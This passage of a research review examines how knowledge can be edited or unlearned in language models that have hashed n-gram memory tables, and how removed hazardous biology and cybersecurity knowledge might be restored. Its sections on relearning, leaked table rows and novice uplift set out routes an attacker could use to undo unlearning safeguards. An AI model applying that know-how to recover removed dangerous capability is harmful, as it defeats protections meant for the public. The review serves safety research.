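The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short n-grams and for those common in Wikipedia, because changing them would affect more unrelated text.

Suppose each vector is a single number. Wording 1 uses n-grams a and b, wording 2 uses b and c, and each wording needs a total change of 1. The n-gram b is common and has a penalty of 1, while a and c have penalties of 0.1. By symmetry, a and c change by the same amount, so setting the derivatives to zero leaves two equations:

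$$1.1\,u_a + u_b = 1, \qquad 2\,u_a + 3\,u_b = 2$$

The solution is 0.77 for a, 0.15 for b and 0.77 for c, which gives each wording 0.92 of the change it needs. With a penalty of 0.1 on all three, the solution would be 0.32, 0.65 and 0.32. The heavier penalty on b reduces the shift in unrelated sentences that contain b from 0.65 to 0.15. But a new wording of the same fact that shares only b also shifts by only 0.15, and a wording that uses none of the three does not change.

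Cai and colleagues calculate the changes for a batch of facts together, because different facts can also share n-grams. If two facts used exactly the same n-grams but needed different changes, the solution would have to be a compromise between them. The method stores the changes separately and leaves the original rows unchanged.

### Results after 2,000 edits

The main test used CounterFact, a set of deliberately false changes to real facts. It has three measures:

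- Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one.
- Generalization is the same share for rewordings that the editor never saw, such as "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language".
- Specificity is the share of prompts about other subjects, such as "The native language of Montesquieu is", for which the model still prefers the true answer to the edit's new one.

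For comparison, Cai and colleagues edited the backbone with *MoEEdit* (2026), which adjusts the experts in one layer together and restricts each change to directions that matter little for ordinary text. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) calls MoEEdit the only known method made specifically for editing models with expert layers. Cai and colleagues also tested direct tuning, a simpler method that trains the memory table's entries on the new answer by ordinary gradient steps. One version changed only the entries read at the end of the subject's name, and another changed those read at every token of the prompt. The results table gives the scores, in percent, with one wording per fact and with five.

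| Method | Wordings per fact | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit | 1 | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| MoEEdit | 5 | 80.7 | 59.8 | 66.0 |
| Direct tuning, end of name | 1 | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| Direct tuning, end of name | 5 | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| Direct tuning, every token | 1 | 93.9 | 40.7 | 66.6 |
| Direct tuning, every token | 5 | 93.8 | 63.2 | 63.6 |
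| EngramEdit | 1 | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
| EngramEdit | 5 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

When each edit used a single wording, MoEEdit and direct tuning at the end of the name both changed the answer to the original prompt almost every time, but MoEEdit failed on about 33% of the unseen rewordings and direct tuning on about 41%. EngramEdit's lead over direct tuning comes mostly from the extra wordings. The lead is 38 points when only EngramEdit uses them and 6 points when both methods do.

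The results were less favorable on ZsRE, a set of factual questions scored by the share of answer tokens the model predicts correctly. EngramEdit scored 97.3% on the edited questions and 93.7% on rewordings, the best of any method. However, it turned 5.25% of predictions on unrelated questions from right to wrong, compared with 2.30% for MoEEdit. After EngramEdit, the model kept about 87% of the unrelated predictions that had been correct. So editing through the table does not always preserve other knowledge better than editing the backbone.

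After a longer run of 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six tests of general language ability and knowledge, with 100 examples each. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences have the same meaning. Cai and colleagues suggest that this task is sensitive because the model can retrieve different edited entries for the two sentences.

### Why most rewordings worked

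Most rewordings probably worked because they repeat the subject's name. If a name has four or more tokens, all three n-grams that end at its last token lie inside it, so the model reads the same entries for every sentence that spells the name that way. Five wordings with three n-grams each could select 15 different n-grams, but the average fact had only 4.7 edited n-grams, which supports this explanation. Generalization was also higher for short n-grams, which fit inside more names. It was 96.4% when Cai and colleagues let the method change only 2-grams, compared with 57.8% when it could change only 4-grams.

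This would also explain why Li's edits carried over so poorly to other wordings. He wrote each fact at the end of the prompt, where the wording varies most, whereas EngramEdit writes it at the end of the name.

Extra wordings help even when a name is short. If a name has two tokens, only its 2-gram stays the same from one wording to the next. Under EngramEdit's default settings, if the n-grams are too rare for the frequency penalty to apply, the penalties are 0.41, 0.11 and 0.06 for the 2-gram, 3-gram and 4-gram. An edit based on one wording would then put 8% of the needed change on the 2-gram, while an edit based on five would put 31% there, because that one change would serve all five wordings. In practice, a few rewordings were enough. CounterFact generalization rose from 75.0% with no rewordings to 95.2% with two and 97.0% with four, and was 97.2% with eight.

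LongCat adds its table's output without a gate, so the results might differ in DeepSeek's or Qwen's models. With a gate, changing a row also changes how much of that row enters the model. Li found that writing a fact could raise the gate's value at that point from 0.02 to 0.99, so a gate does not necessarily block an edit. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their equations for gated tables but report experiments only on LongCat.

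### Questions that do not name the subject

MQuAKE, a third test, uses questions that combine two to four facts. In one case, the edits make Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state, and the question is who leads the country Santos is a citizen of. When Cai and colleagues asked for a direct answer, the edited model was right in about 6% of 3,000 cases. When they let it reason in writing first, it was right in about 25%, compared with 8.5% for the next-best method and less than 1% for MoEEdit.

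The question does not mention the United Kingdom, so the model reads the second edit only after it has written that name itself. Li found the same limit in his small models. He stored two facts, such as the name of a user's doctor and the doctor's employer, and asked where the doctor worked. The model answered 90.6% of such questions correctly when they happened to end in the words of the second stored fact, and 12.9% when they did not.

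A user who asks about "Africa's highest mountain" avoids the rows for "Kilimanjaro", but a model that reasons in writing may produce the name and then read the edited rows anyway, which helps someone trying to remove the fact. The edit may have no effect if the model answers directly.

### Wordings that miss the edited rows

Cai and colleagues also found that 78 of 4,000 unseen rewordings (1.95%) contained no n-gram that the method had edited for the fact in question. These accounted for 50.36% of all generalization failures. By that count, the edit failed on about 70 of the 78 (90%). The unedited model preferred the old answer about equally often, so the edit seems to have had no effect on these rewordings. The edit succeeded on 97% to 99% of rewordings that did contain an edited n-gram.

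The rewordings that missed the changed rows probably had a one-token name after a word that didn't precede it in any of the five wordings. Such a name has no n-gram of its own, and five wordings cannot cover every word that might come before it.

The other main cause of failure was conflict between facts that shared an edited n-gram. After 5,000 edits, 433 facts shared one with another fact, including 48 of the 49 facts for which the edit failed even on its original prompt. Such overlaps may be more common when a developer removes a whole hazardous subject than they are in CounterFact, because related compounds and organisms often share parts of their names. But overlapping edits are less likely to conflict if they all move the model towards the same refusal.

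### Swapping one name's rows for another's

A table can also have one row per token, whatever the words before it. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced part of some feed-forward layers with such a table. With $x$ for the input to the layer and $U[t]$ for the row of the current token $t$, the layer computes

$$\text{output} = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot U[t]\big)$$

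SiLU is a function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The row depends only on the token, while the vector it is multiplied by depends on context.

Sadhukhan and colleagues replaced the row for "Spain" with the row for "Germany" in every such layer. The model then completed "The capital of Spain is" with "Berlin" instead of "Madrid". When they used the rows for the Czech Republic at the words "United States of America", the model wrote a paragraph about Prague. If two names had different numbers of tokens, replacing each of the old name's rows with the average of the new name's rows often worked. These are individual demonstrations, without a success rate over a test set.

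This kind of edit applies wherever the word appears, so it does not have EngramEdit's problem with the word before a one-token name. But it replaces everything the row contributes about Spain, so a developer could not use it to change the capital without also affecting the currency. Making the change permanent for a longer name would also affect other phrases, since "United" also appears in "United Kingdom".

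It is also unclear whether the swap removes any facts. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the rows as addresses that determine which information the layer retrieves from $W_{\text{down}}$, an ordinary grid of weights shared by all tokens. If that is right, the information about Madrid is still in the grid after the swap, but the layer no longer retrieves it for "Spain".

### Overwriting an answer and erasing it

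The old answer clearly survives EngramEdit's edits, which, like STEM's swaps, were not tests of deletion. Cai and colleagues took 5,850 prompts on which their edits had worked and switched off only the stored changes for the fact in each prompt. The model went back to preferring the old answer on 5,228 of them. The remaining 11% is about the share of prompts on which the unedited model already preferred the new answer. Switching off the same number of changes for other facts undid none of the edits.

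If the developer published the weights, users could leave out the stored changes too. Writing the changes into the table would prevent this, but the changes would then affect other phrases that share the rows.

An edit may also succeed by outweighing knowledge in the backbone. EngramEdit allows the trial vector to be up to 32 times as large as the table's usual output at that point, and a limit of eight times worked about as well. We can't tell from these limits how large the vectors became, but both are high enough that the new signal could overwhelm an old one.

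The scoring would not reveal an old answer that survived in this way. An edit passes if the model gives the new answer, "English", a probability of 0.40 and the old answer, "French", a probability of 0.35, but users would still see "French" about a third of the time. A test of deletion would have to measure the old answer's probability by itself.

No published method appears to unlearn facts through a pretrained n-gram table. *ZeroUnlearn* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapts editing to unlearning in ordinary weights by steering sensitive inputs to a neutral state and removing their original internal representation. A table version could use EngramEdit's equations with a neutral target, then change the original rows so they no longer push the model towards the old answer.

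Exact erasure is possible in a simpler kind of memory. The model in *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) stores facts from the text it is currently reading by adding them into one vector. To erase a fact, the system recomputes what that fact's words added and subtracts it. Accuracy on the erased fact fell from 82.5% to 4.3%, close to the 3.8% expected from guessing, and the other facts were unharmed. A row in a pretrained table is also built from many small additions, but each one depended on the state of the whole model at that point in training. A developer would need a record of every addition to subtract one document's share.

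### Other wordings, spellings and languages

A 97% success rate is good for an edit but may be poor for a deletion, because someone looking for a deleted fact can keep rewording the question. If each wording had an independent 2% chance of missing the edited rows, someone who tried 50 wordings would have a 64% chance of finding at least one that missed them. In practice, the chances are not independent. When the subject has a long name, the model reads the edited rows for every question that spells the name as expected, but it may read none of them for a question that describes the subject without naming it.

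Research on ordinary models shows that a few direct questions can miss much of what a model still knows. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) counts a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every one of several paraphrases. This raised measured knowledge by 31% over a single wording in the original Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and by up to 43% after unlearning. *ShadowBench* (2026) tests knowledge indirectly associated with a person or thing. After unlearning with NPO, Qwen3-8B reproduced much less of the correct text when asked about the unlearning targets by name, but kept 65% of its accuracy on the indirect questions. Part of that loss in accuracy was general damage, since accuracy on a control test also fell to 76%.

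Spelling matters more for a hashed table than for an ordinary network. The token merging that Cheng and colleagues built into Engram handles capitals and spaces, but not misspellings, abbreviations or synonyms. "Killimanjaro" probably breaks into different tokens from "Kilimanjaro", and a chemical may have a systematic name, several trade names and a registry number. The backbone can often recover the meaning of a misspelled word, so the model may answer from a fact stored in the backbone without using any row on the developer's list.

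The evidence is mixed on whether unlearning in one language carries over to others. According to *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026), unlearning mostly affects the language in which researchers apply it, with some transfer between similar languages such as English and French. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that forgetting often transfers in part, and that unlearning in several languages at once works better than unlearning in one, even for languages left out. The choice of languages may partly explain the difference, since *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) found that transfer depends on how closely the languages are related, whether they share a script, and how prominent they were in training.

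Even when unlearning transfers between languages, the transfer is incomplete. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested unlearning with NPO in eight languages. For each, some facts that the model could no longer give in that language were still available in languages left out of the unlearning. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) extended the search to 174 combinations of language and script and found that unlearned information was still accessible in many of them.

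Edits can transfer between languages in these models because the languages partly share internal representations, but a hashed table has no such sharing. The Russian spelling "Килиманджаро" selects none of the rows for "Kilimanjaro", except by chance collision, so clearing the English rows would leave the Russian ones intact. English and Swahili use the same spelling, so an edit to rows selected by the name alone would probably work in both. Edits might transfer better across scripts in a memory layer, or a design like that of Zheng and colleagues, because its addresses come from the model's internal state.

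Changing only the English rows leaves the fact available in Russian if the table also stored it from Russian documents, or if the backbone learned it from text in either language. If the model learned the fact only from English text and stored it only in the table, the Russian rows would not contain it, so the model could not give it in Russian even with those rows intact.

A deletion experiment could separate these cases. A researcher would remove a set of facts through their English names, then ask for each fact by name, by description, with spelling mistakes and in several languages, and count it as deleted only if every attempt failed. The researcher would also ask the same questions with the whole table turned off. If the model still answered correctly, the backbone can supply that fact, so clearing more rows would not remove it. This could be true of a large share of the facts in DeepSeek's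 model, which kept nearly half of its PopQA score without its table.

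## Can removed knowledge be restored?

A model can fail every question about a fact and still have the fact in its weights. In the simplified Kilimanjaro case, where the backbone and the table both add to the score for "Tanzania", the probability is 0.5 if neither has learned the fact. A developer can also reach 0.5 by leaving a backbone contribution of 2 in place and writing −2 into the table. Both models give the same answers, but if later training erases the −2, the second model's probability rises to 0.88. A relearning test distinguishes the two cases by retraining the model briefly and measuring how much of the knowledge returns.

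### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

In the simplest relearning test, a researcher retrains the model on the text it was supposed to forget. Fast recovery suggests that the knowledge was never removed, but the retraining may also have taught it again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on some and tested it on the others. Any facts it recovered in that test must have remained in the weights.

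Their definition of removal is strict. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, a model that had truly lost the date would have ended up with the same weights, apart from the randomness of training. With $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can compute this for a large model, so the retraining test stands in for it.

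Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B. They split each set of facts into five groups of 157 questions, retrained on four groups and tested on the fifth. Their measure was the recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

If the original model scores 80% and the unlearned model recovers to 72%, the rate is 72/80, or 90%. Complete removal would still give a rate of about 31% (25/80), because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time.

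For facts learned in pretraining, including a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU and the other two methods tested. These figures are for unlearning that lowered the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5%, but stronger unlearning often failed the test too.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays that Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the three methods brought the recovery rate for these birthdays below 35%, close to what guessing would give. Facts learned in brief fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Models usually learn about TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning too, so a method that resists relearning on TOFU is only weak evidence that hazardous biology can be removed as well.

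Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss facts that a method has hidden in separate parts of the model, because retraining on one fact would then not uncover another. An edited memory table could easily hide facts this way. *EngramEdit* stores a separate change for each n-gram, so retraining on one compound could leave the change that masks another compound untouched. The test would then count the second fact as removed when it was only hidden. On a table model, a researcher would also have to switch the edits off and see which old answers return.

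### Relearning results since 2024

Most newer methods still fail to some degree. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The RMU version regained an average of 27 percentage points of accuracy across biology and cybersecurity, and a newer variant of RMU regained 30. Some versions regained almost nothing, but either the unlearning had barely changed them or their general ability had collapsed. Low recovery is therefore a good result only if the method lowered the score in the first place and the model still works.

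According to *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026), retraining can restore removed knowledge because unlearning mostly changes a model's internal states along the directions in which they vary most, and retraining easily reverses those changes. Changes along directions in which they vary less are harder to reverse, and a method that uses them reduced how much knowledge retraining recovered on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions.

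*Spectral Unlearning* (November 2026) has one of the best results so far. Its method computes each update for a whole matrix of weights at once instead of one weight at a time. After unlearning with this method and NPO, then retraining on a tenth of the removed data, the model stayed close to one that had never seen that data, as measured by how much of an answer a prompt must supply before the model can complete the rest. By contrast, the method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted relearning better than NPO but not as well as a model trained without the data.

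*BLADE* (2026) shows that a good score before retraining doesn't guarantee that forgetting will last. In one TOFU test, its method scored 0.97 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and answer quality, against 0.83 for the next best, but retraining on the removed answers undid part of the forgetting. This is a harsh test, because the same retraining would also teach those answers to a model that had never seen them.

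### Erasing from the token-embedding table

Every language model already has one lookup table, which supplies the starting vector for each token. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspected that knowledge left in this table helps models relearn what was removed. Their method, EMBER, splits the table's rows into components, each shared by a small group of related tokens such as "Harry", "Hogwarts" and "wand", and subtracts the components that belong to the unwanted concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this changed between 22 and 174 rows per concept, at most 0.14% of the vocabulary.

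The experiments covered 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, the Second World War and cannabis. The unedited Llama model correctly answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about them. The table gives accuracy, in percent, after erasure and after retraining on a few paragraphs about the concept. CRISP and SNMF are two other methods that edit the feed-forward layers.

| Method | After erasure | After retraining |
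|---|---|---|
| RMU | 23 | 70 |
| RMU with EMBER | 22 | 47 |
| CRISP | 37 | 76 |
| CRISP with EMBER | 27 | 52 |
| SNMF with EMBER | 29 | 35 |

RMU looked equally successful with and without EMBER until the retraining. Editing the token table alone left accuracy at 46%, so editing either the table or the backbone by itself was not enough. This fits the view that knowledge is spread out, but it also means editing a lookup table can make erasure last longer when the developer edits the backbone too. The same may be true of an Engram table, but nobody has tested this.

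The most durable combination lowered accuracy on similar topics from 92% to 76% and the MMLU score from 65.0 to 60.4. The edits also cover only English tokens. Some models reuse the same vectors to convert the final state into words, and Suslik and colleagues left that output copy unchanged because editing it badly damaged the text. They acknowledge that an attacker could in principle use the intact copy to undo the erasure.

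### Models that never saw the knowledge

Data filtering is the baseline for all of these methods, because a filtered model has little hidden knowledge to restore. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words, or 8% to 9% of the documents. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests.

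O'Brien and colleagues then retrained the models on up to 305 million tokens of the biology papers supplied with WMDP. The filtered models resisted this for 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models protected by the best methods applied after training. The main method in that comparison was circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal states on hazardous text, much as RMU does.

A second test distinguishes hidden knowledge from absent knowledge even more clearly. O'Brien and colleagues retrained the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which teaches almost nothing about dangerous biology. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, so it had suppressed the knowledge without removing it. The filtered models' scores did not change.

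The protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues note that the 10,000-step attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. They think an attacker would find good training data harder to get than computing power, noting that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to produce. Their models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly.

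Filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from biology abstracts, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the abstracts, but no defence or combination of defences withstood retraining together with supplied text.

### Who controls the table

How easily someone can restore cleared rows depends on who holds the table. In a hosted model, the developer keeps all the weights and users only send text. The developer could give a vetted laboratory the full table and everyone else a version with some rows cleared. Li showed, in table models with up to 1.22 billion parameters, that one backbone can be used with different rows for different users. For each request, the server swapped in that user's personal facts, which took up about 88 kilobytes, and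 no facts leaked between users. But Li added new rows, and nobody appears to have tested withholding pretrained ones.

Storage should not be an obstacle. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) describes how to keep an Engram table in shared memory outside the graphics processors. A provider could store one full table there with a short list of exceptions. For DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 10,000 hazardous 3-grams would select at most 160,000 rows across the two table layers. With 256 one-byte numbers per row, those rows would take up about 41 megabytes, or 0.02% of the table.

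Hosting doesn't prevent the recovery of facts that are also stored in the backbone. If the developer offers a service for retraining the hosted model, customers might use it to restore those facts, so the developer would have to run relearning tests on the service too.

In an open-weight release, the developer can publish the table without the hazardous rows, but can't control what other people add. Hou and Wang (2026), in *When to Adapt*, attached small hashed n-gram tables to Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, two finished models built without them. They froze the backbone and trained only the new parts. With 1,000 medical exam questions as training data, the 4-billion-parameter model improved on such questions. Across their experiments, the models kept at least 99.4% of their average performance on other subjects. An outsider can therefore add a working table with little training data and without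 retraining the backbone. The table may not have contained new medical facts, however, because 1,000 questions cover little medicine and training on them may mainly have helped the model use information already stored in the backbone.

If the removed rows still exist somewhere else, copying them back is a greater danger than retraining. DeepSeek has already published its full table, so releasing a cleaned version would not affect the copies people have downloaded. If a developer published only the cleaned version, a leak of the 41-megabyte file would still let anyone with the same backbone restore the original rows exactly. Roland and colleagues measured a similar effect in GRAM, where raising a module's strength from zero to one restored the model's knowledge of that module's subject to the level of an ordinary model. Deleting modules before an open release therefore works only as long as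 the deleted modules stay private.

Restoring a document deleted from a text store takes no training, since a user can paste it into the prompt or, if the model is open, build another store. A host can still control its own store, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting only trusted users' requests reach a database of sensitive knowledge.

### Whether easy removal means easy restoration

Knowledge is easy to add back to a memory table for the same reasons it is easy to remove. Laguna and colleagues list easy deletion and the ability to add entries without retraining as advantages of their image classifier. In language models, a memory layer could often learn a trivia answer by changing as few as 25 rows at each training step. Li could write a fact into an Engram table in under a millisecond with a formula, or in about a second with a few training steps. Both methods leave almost everything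 else in the model unchanged, so an attacker could use them without making the model worse.

An attacker must already know a fact to write it into a row, so someone who adds the missing step of a dangerous process to a table gains little beyond a convenient place to keep it. Researchers worry about relearning because it can recover facts the attacker didn't supply. Deeb and Roger, for example, retrained a model on some facts and recovered others. If each fact really is stored in its own rows, a known fact would be easy to restore, but training on it would change only its own rows and leave those of unknown facts blank.

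This defence fails if the rows act as identifiers, because a new row that points to the right compound could bring back facts the attacker never had. The earlier experiment with substitute rows would therefore also measure how well a cleared table resists relearning. Copying the original rows back restores their contents whichever reading is correct, even for an attacker who knows none of them.

### An untrained backbone and a cleared table

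A backbone that never saw the hazardous facts in training would have none to recover, so it should be better protected than one whose table a developer cleared after ordinary training. DeepSeek's backbone may contain more knowledge than the suppression tests showed, because it never had to answer without the table during training. A short round of retraining on harmless facts might train it to answer without the table, and could also restore hazardous facts that it had partly learned.

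The evidence on whether removed knowledge can be restored comes from models without memory tables. O'Brien and colleagues measured how well filtered models resist retraining, and GRAM's modules withstood it about as well as filtering did. No published relearning test seems to cover a model whose memory table was cleared, or one in which only the table learned from hazardous text. A researcher could compare both with a memory-table model trained on filtered data. Each model would be retrained on half of the removed facts and tested on the other half, once with the table frozen and once with the backbone frozen. If facts from the other half returned while the table was frozen, they must have been in the backbone.

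Even if all three models resisted retraining equally well, filtering would still have the advantage that nobody could leak the hazardous rows, because they would never have existed. The drawback is that the developer could not serve those rows to a vetted laboratory, though a database of documents could replace some of what they would have provided. None of the three designs would stop a user from putting a dangerous document into the prompt. That user could already read the document without a model, so the added risk depends on how much the model helps them understand and apply it.

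## Is dangerous capability made of facts that a table can hold?

Understanding and applying a dangerous document takes more than facts. The table separates four kinds of hazardous knowledge, with harmless examples.

| Kind of knowledge | Harmless example | Could a row for a two- or three-token phrase carry it? |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania | Yes, if the text names the subject |
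| Procedures with many steps | A bread recipe | Only pieces, such as facts about an ingredient |
| Practical troubleshooting | Working out why a loaf did not rise | Only background facts about possible causes |
| Skill at finding new weaknesses | Finding a flaw in a new kind of lock | No, because nobody knows the flaw yet |

### Facts and procedures

Lookup works best for isolated facts, and the cleanest deletions so far have been of such facts. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) covers 12,228 deletions from the database of a limited-memory model. After deletion, the model's weights supplied the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time. Nearly all the remaining correct answers came from what the model could still retrieve from the database. The database stored text, and training had kept most facts out of the model's weights, so the result doesn't carry over to a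 memory table trained together with its backbone.

A procedure is harder to store in a table than a fact. In a recipe, the words "leave it for" might be followed by "an hour" for dough and "five minutes" for tea, but a hashed n-gram table reads the same rows in both cases. Engram's gate is never negative, so it can strengthen or weaken a push towards "an hour" but can't turn it into a push towards "five minutes". The backbone has to keep track of what the cook is making and which step comes next. A memory layer is less limited, because the running state selects its rows and may represent both the dough and the stage it has reached, but the backbone still has to compute that state.

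Clearing facts could nevertheless spoil a procedure. If a procedure needs ten facts and the model still gets each one right with a probability of 80%, it gets all ten right only about 11% of the time ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$), assuming the losses are independent. A modest drop on a fact quiz might then mean a large drop in how often the model gives a complete procedure. This protects only against users who can't look up the missing facts elsewhere.

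### What WMDP's questions measure

WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark used in most unlearning research, does not separate these kinds of knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer also appears in the texts that WMDP supplies for unlearning. One did for 92.9% of the biology questions but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions, and many of the matches were coincidences. The paper concludes that a substantial fraction of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those texts. A developer who used the texts to list hazardous phrases would therefore miss the rows used to answer many of the questions.

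Some WMDP questions may not depend on a stored association. According to *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), WMDP tests higher-level reasoning more than recall of memorized associations. Its method, which redirects the model's internal states while it runs, lowered Zephyr-7B's cybersecurity score from 43.10% to 26.47%, close to chance. It didn't change any weights, so whatever the model knew was still in its parameters. If WMDP depends heavily on reasoning, zeroing a memory table should lower scores on it less than on a trivia test such as PopQA.

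### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT; Götting et al., 2025) measures something closer to the help a person would want in a laboratory. Its questions cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong, and exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* counts 279 questions, 172 of which need images, so a text-only model can take the other 107.

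The format makes guessing much less useful than on WMDP. A model or person has to pick out every true statement from a list of four to ten. Random guessing would get a list of four right about once in 16 tries and a list of ten about once in 1,024. Human experts averaged 22.2% with 15 to 30 minutes per question and any resource except language models and colleagues. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

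A table could contribute to these answers, but it probably can't produce many of them by itself. For the loaf that did not rise, the rows for "old yeast" might contain the fact that yeast dies with age. But choosing between old yeast, hot water and a cold kitchen to explain the failure means weighing everything the baker has described. Ten yes-or-no observations can combine in 1,024 ways, and no two- or three-token phrase identifies one of those combinations.

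*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured how much AI models help beginners answer such questions. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions, alternating between internet access alone and internet access with AI models. On the VCT, they scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, compared with 22.2% for experts. On a similar test about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider possible weapons, they scored 10.4% without AI and 41.3% with it, compared with 31.0% for experts.

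Another of the study's tasks hints at where the benefit came from. A different group of novices, who had programming experience, worked on a virus-design problem, and all of them received the key scientific paper. AI access did not help them. The average score was 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that because everyone had the paper, the task required reading rather than searching for information. If so, some of the models' help on other tasks was recall, which is the part a developer might remove. The evidence is weak, because the participants' instructions accidentally lacked a required section and the models sometimes refused to answer.

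### Trials in a laboratory

Laboratory work also requires manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The tasks were proxies for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the researchers told participants the goals but not the methods.

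The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of 76 without it (6.6%). Of those with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but chance could explain the difference ($p = 0.059$). Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

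So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. People with AI also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 monitored steps in the procedures.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reported from chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks that many people failed the DNA task because they used the wrong materials or method, although the low success rate had seemed to show that hands-on skill was the obstacle. Of the 60 people with AI who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as choosing correctly, but many had asked for extra pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, 27 had the wrong pieces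 and another four had the wrong method, which left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve of them did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

Bad advice from the models was part of the problem, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The trial's result is therefore a poor guide to how much current models can help a novice.

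The reanalysis also matters for memory tables because, to choose the right pieces, a model had to compare DNA sequences that participants were free to show it. A model that gets better at this has become better at reasoning about material it is given, and clearing table rows that hold facts about viruses would probably not reverse that improvement.

Other practical skills are outside the model. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without, while learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard. Training text doesn't contain muscle memory, so there is none to delete from the table or the backbone. A model may still have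 written advice that shortens the practice, but a student learning to grow harmless cells would use the same advice.

### A result that no store could have held

Cybersecurity is the hardest case for removal, because an attacker often wants a weakness that nobody has found. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in July, the company's Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was a candidate for a US standard. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this attack. Finding, developing and checking it took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in model usage.

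HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier mathematicians had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would permit an attack if someone could find it efficiently, but they had not established whether HAWK's lattice had a symmetry that could be found this way. Mythos found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, this cut the expected work of recovering a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ operations, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remained impractical to break. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the main finding and withdrew their scheme on July 29, the day after Anthropic published.

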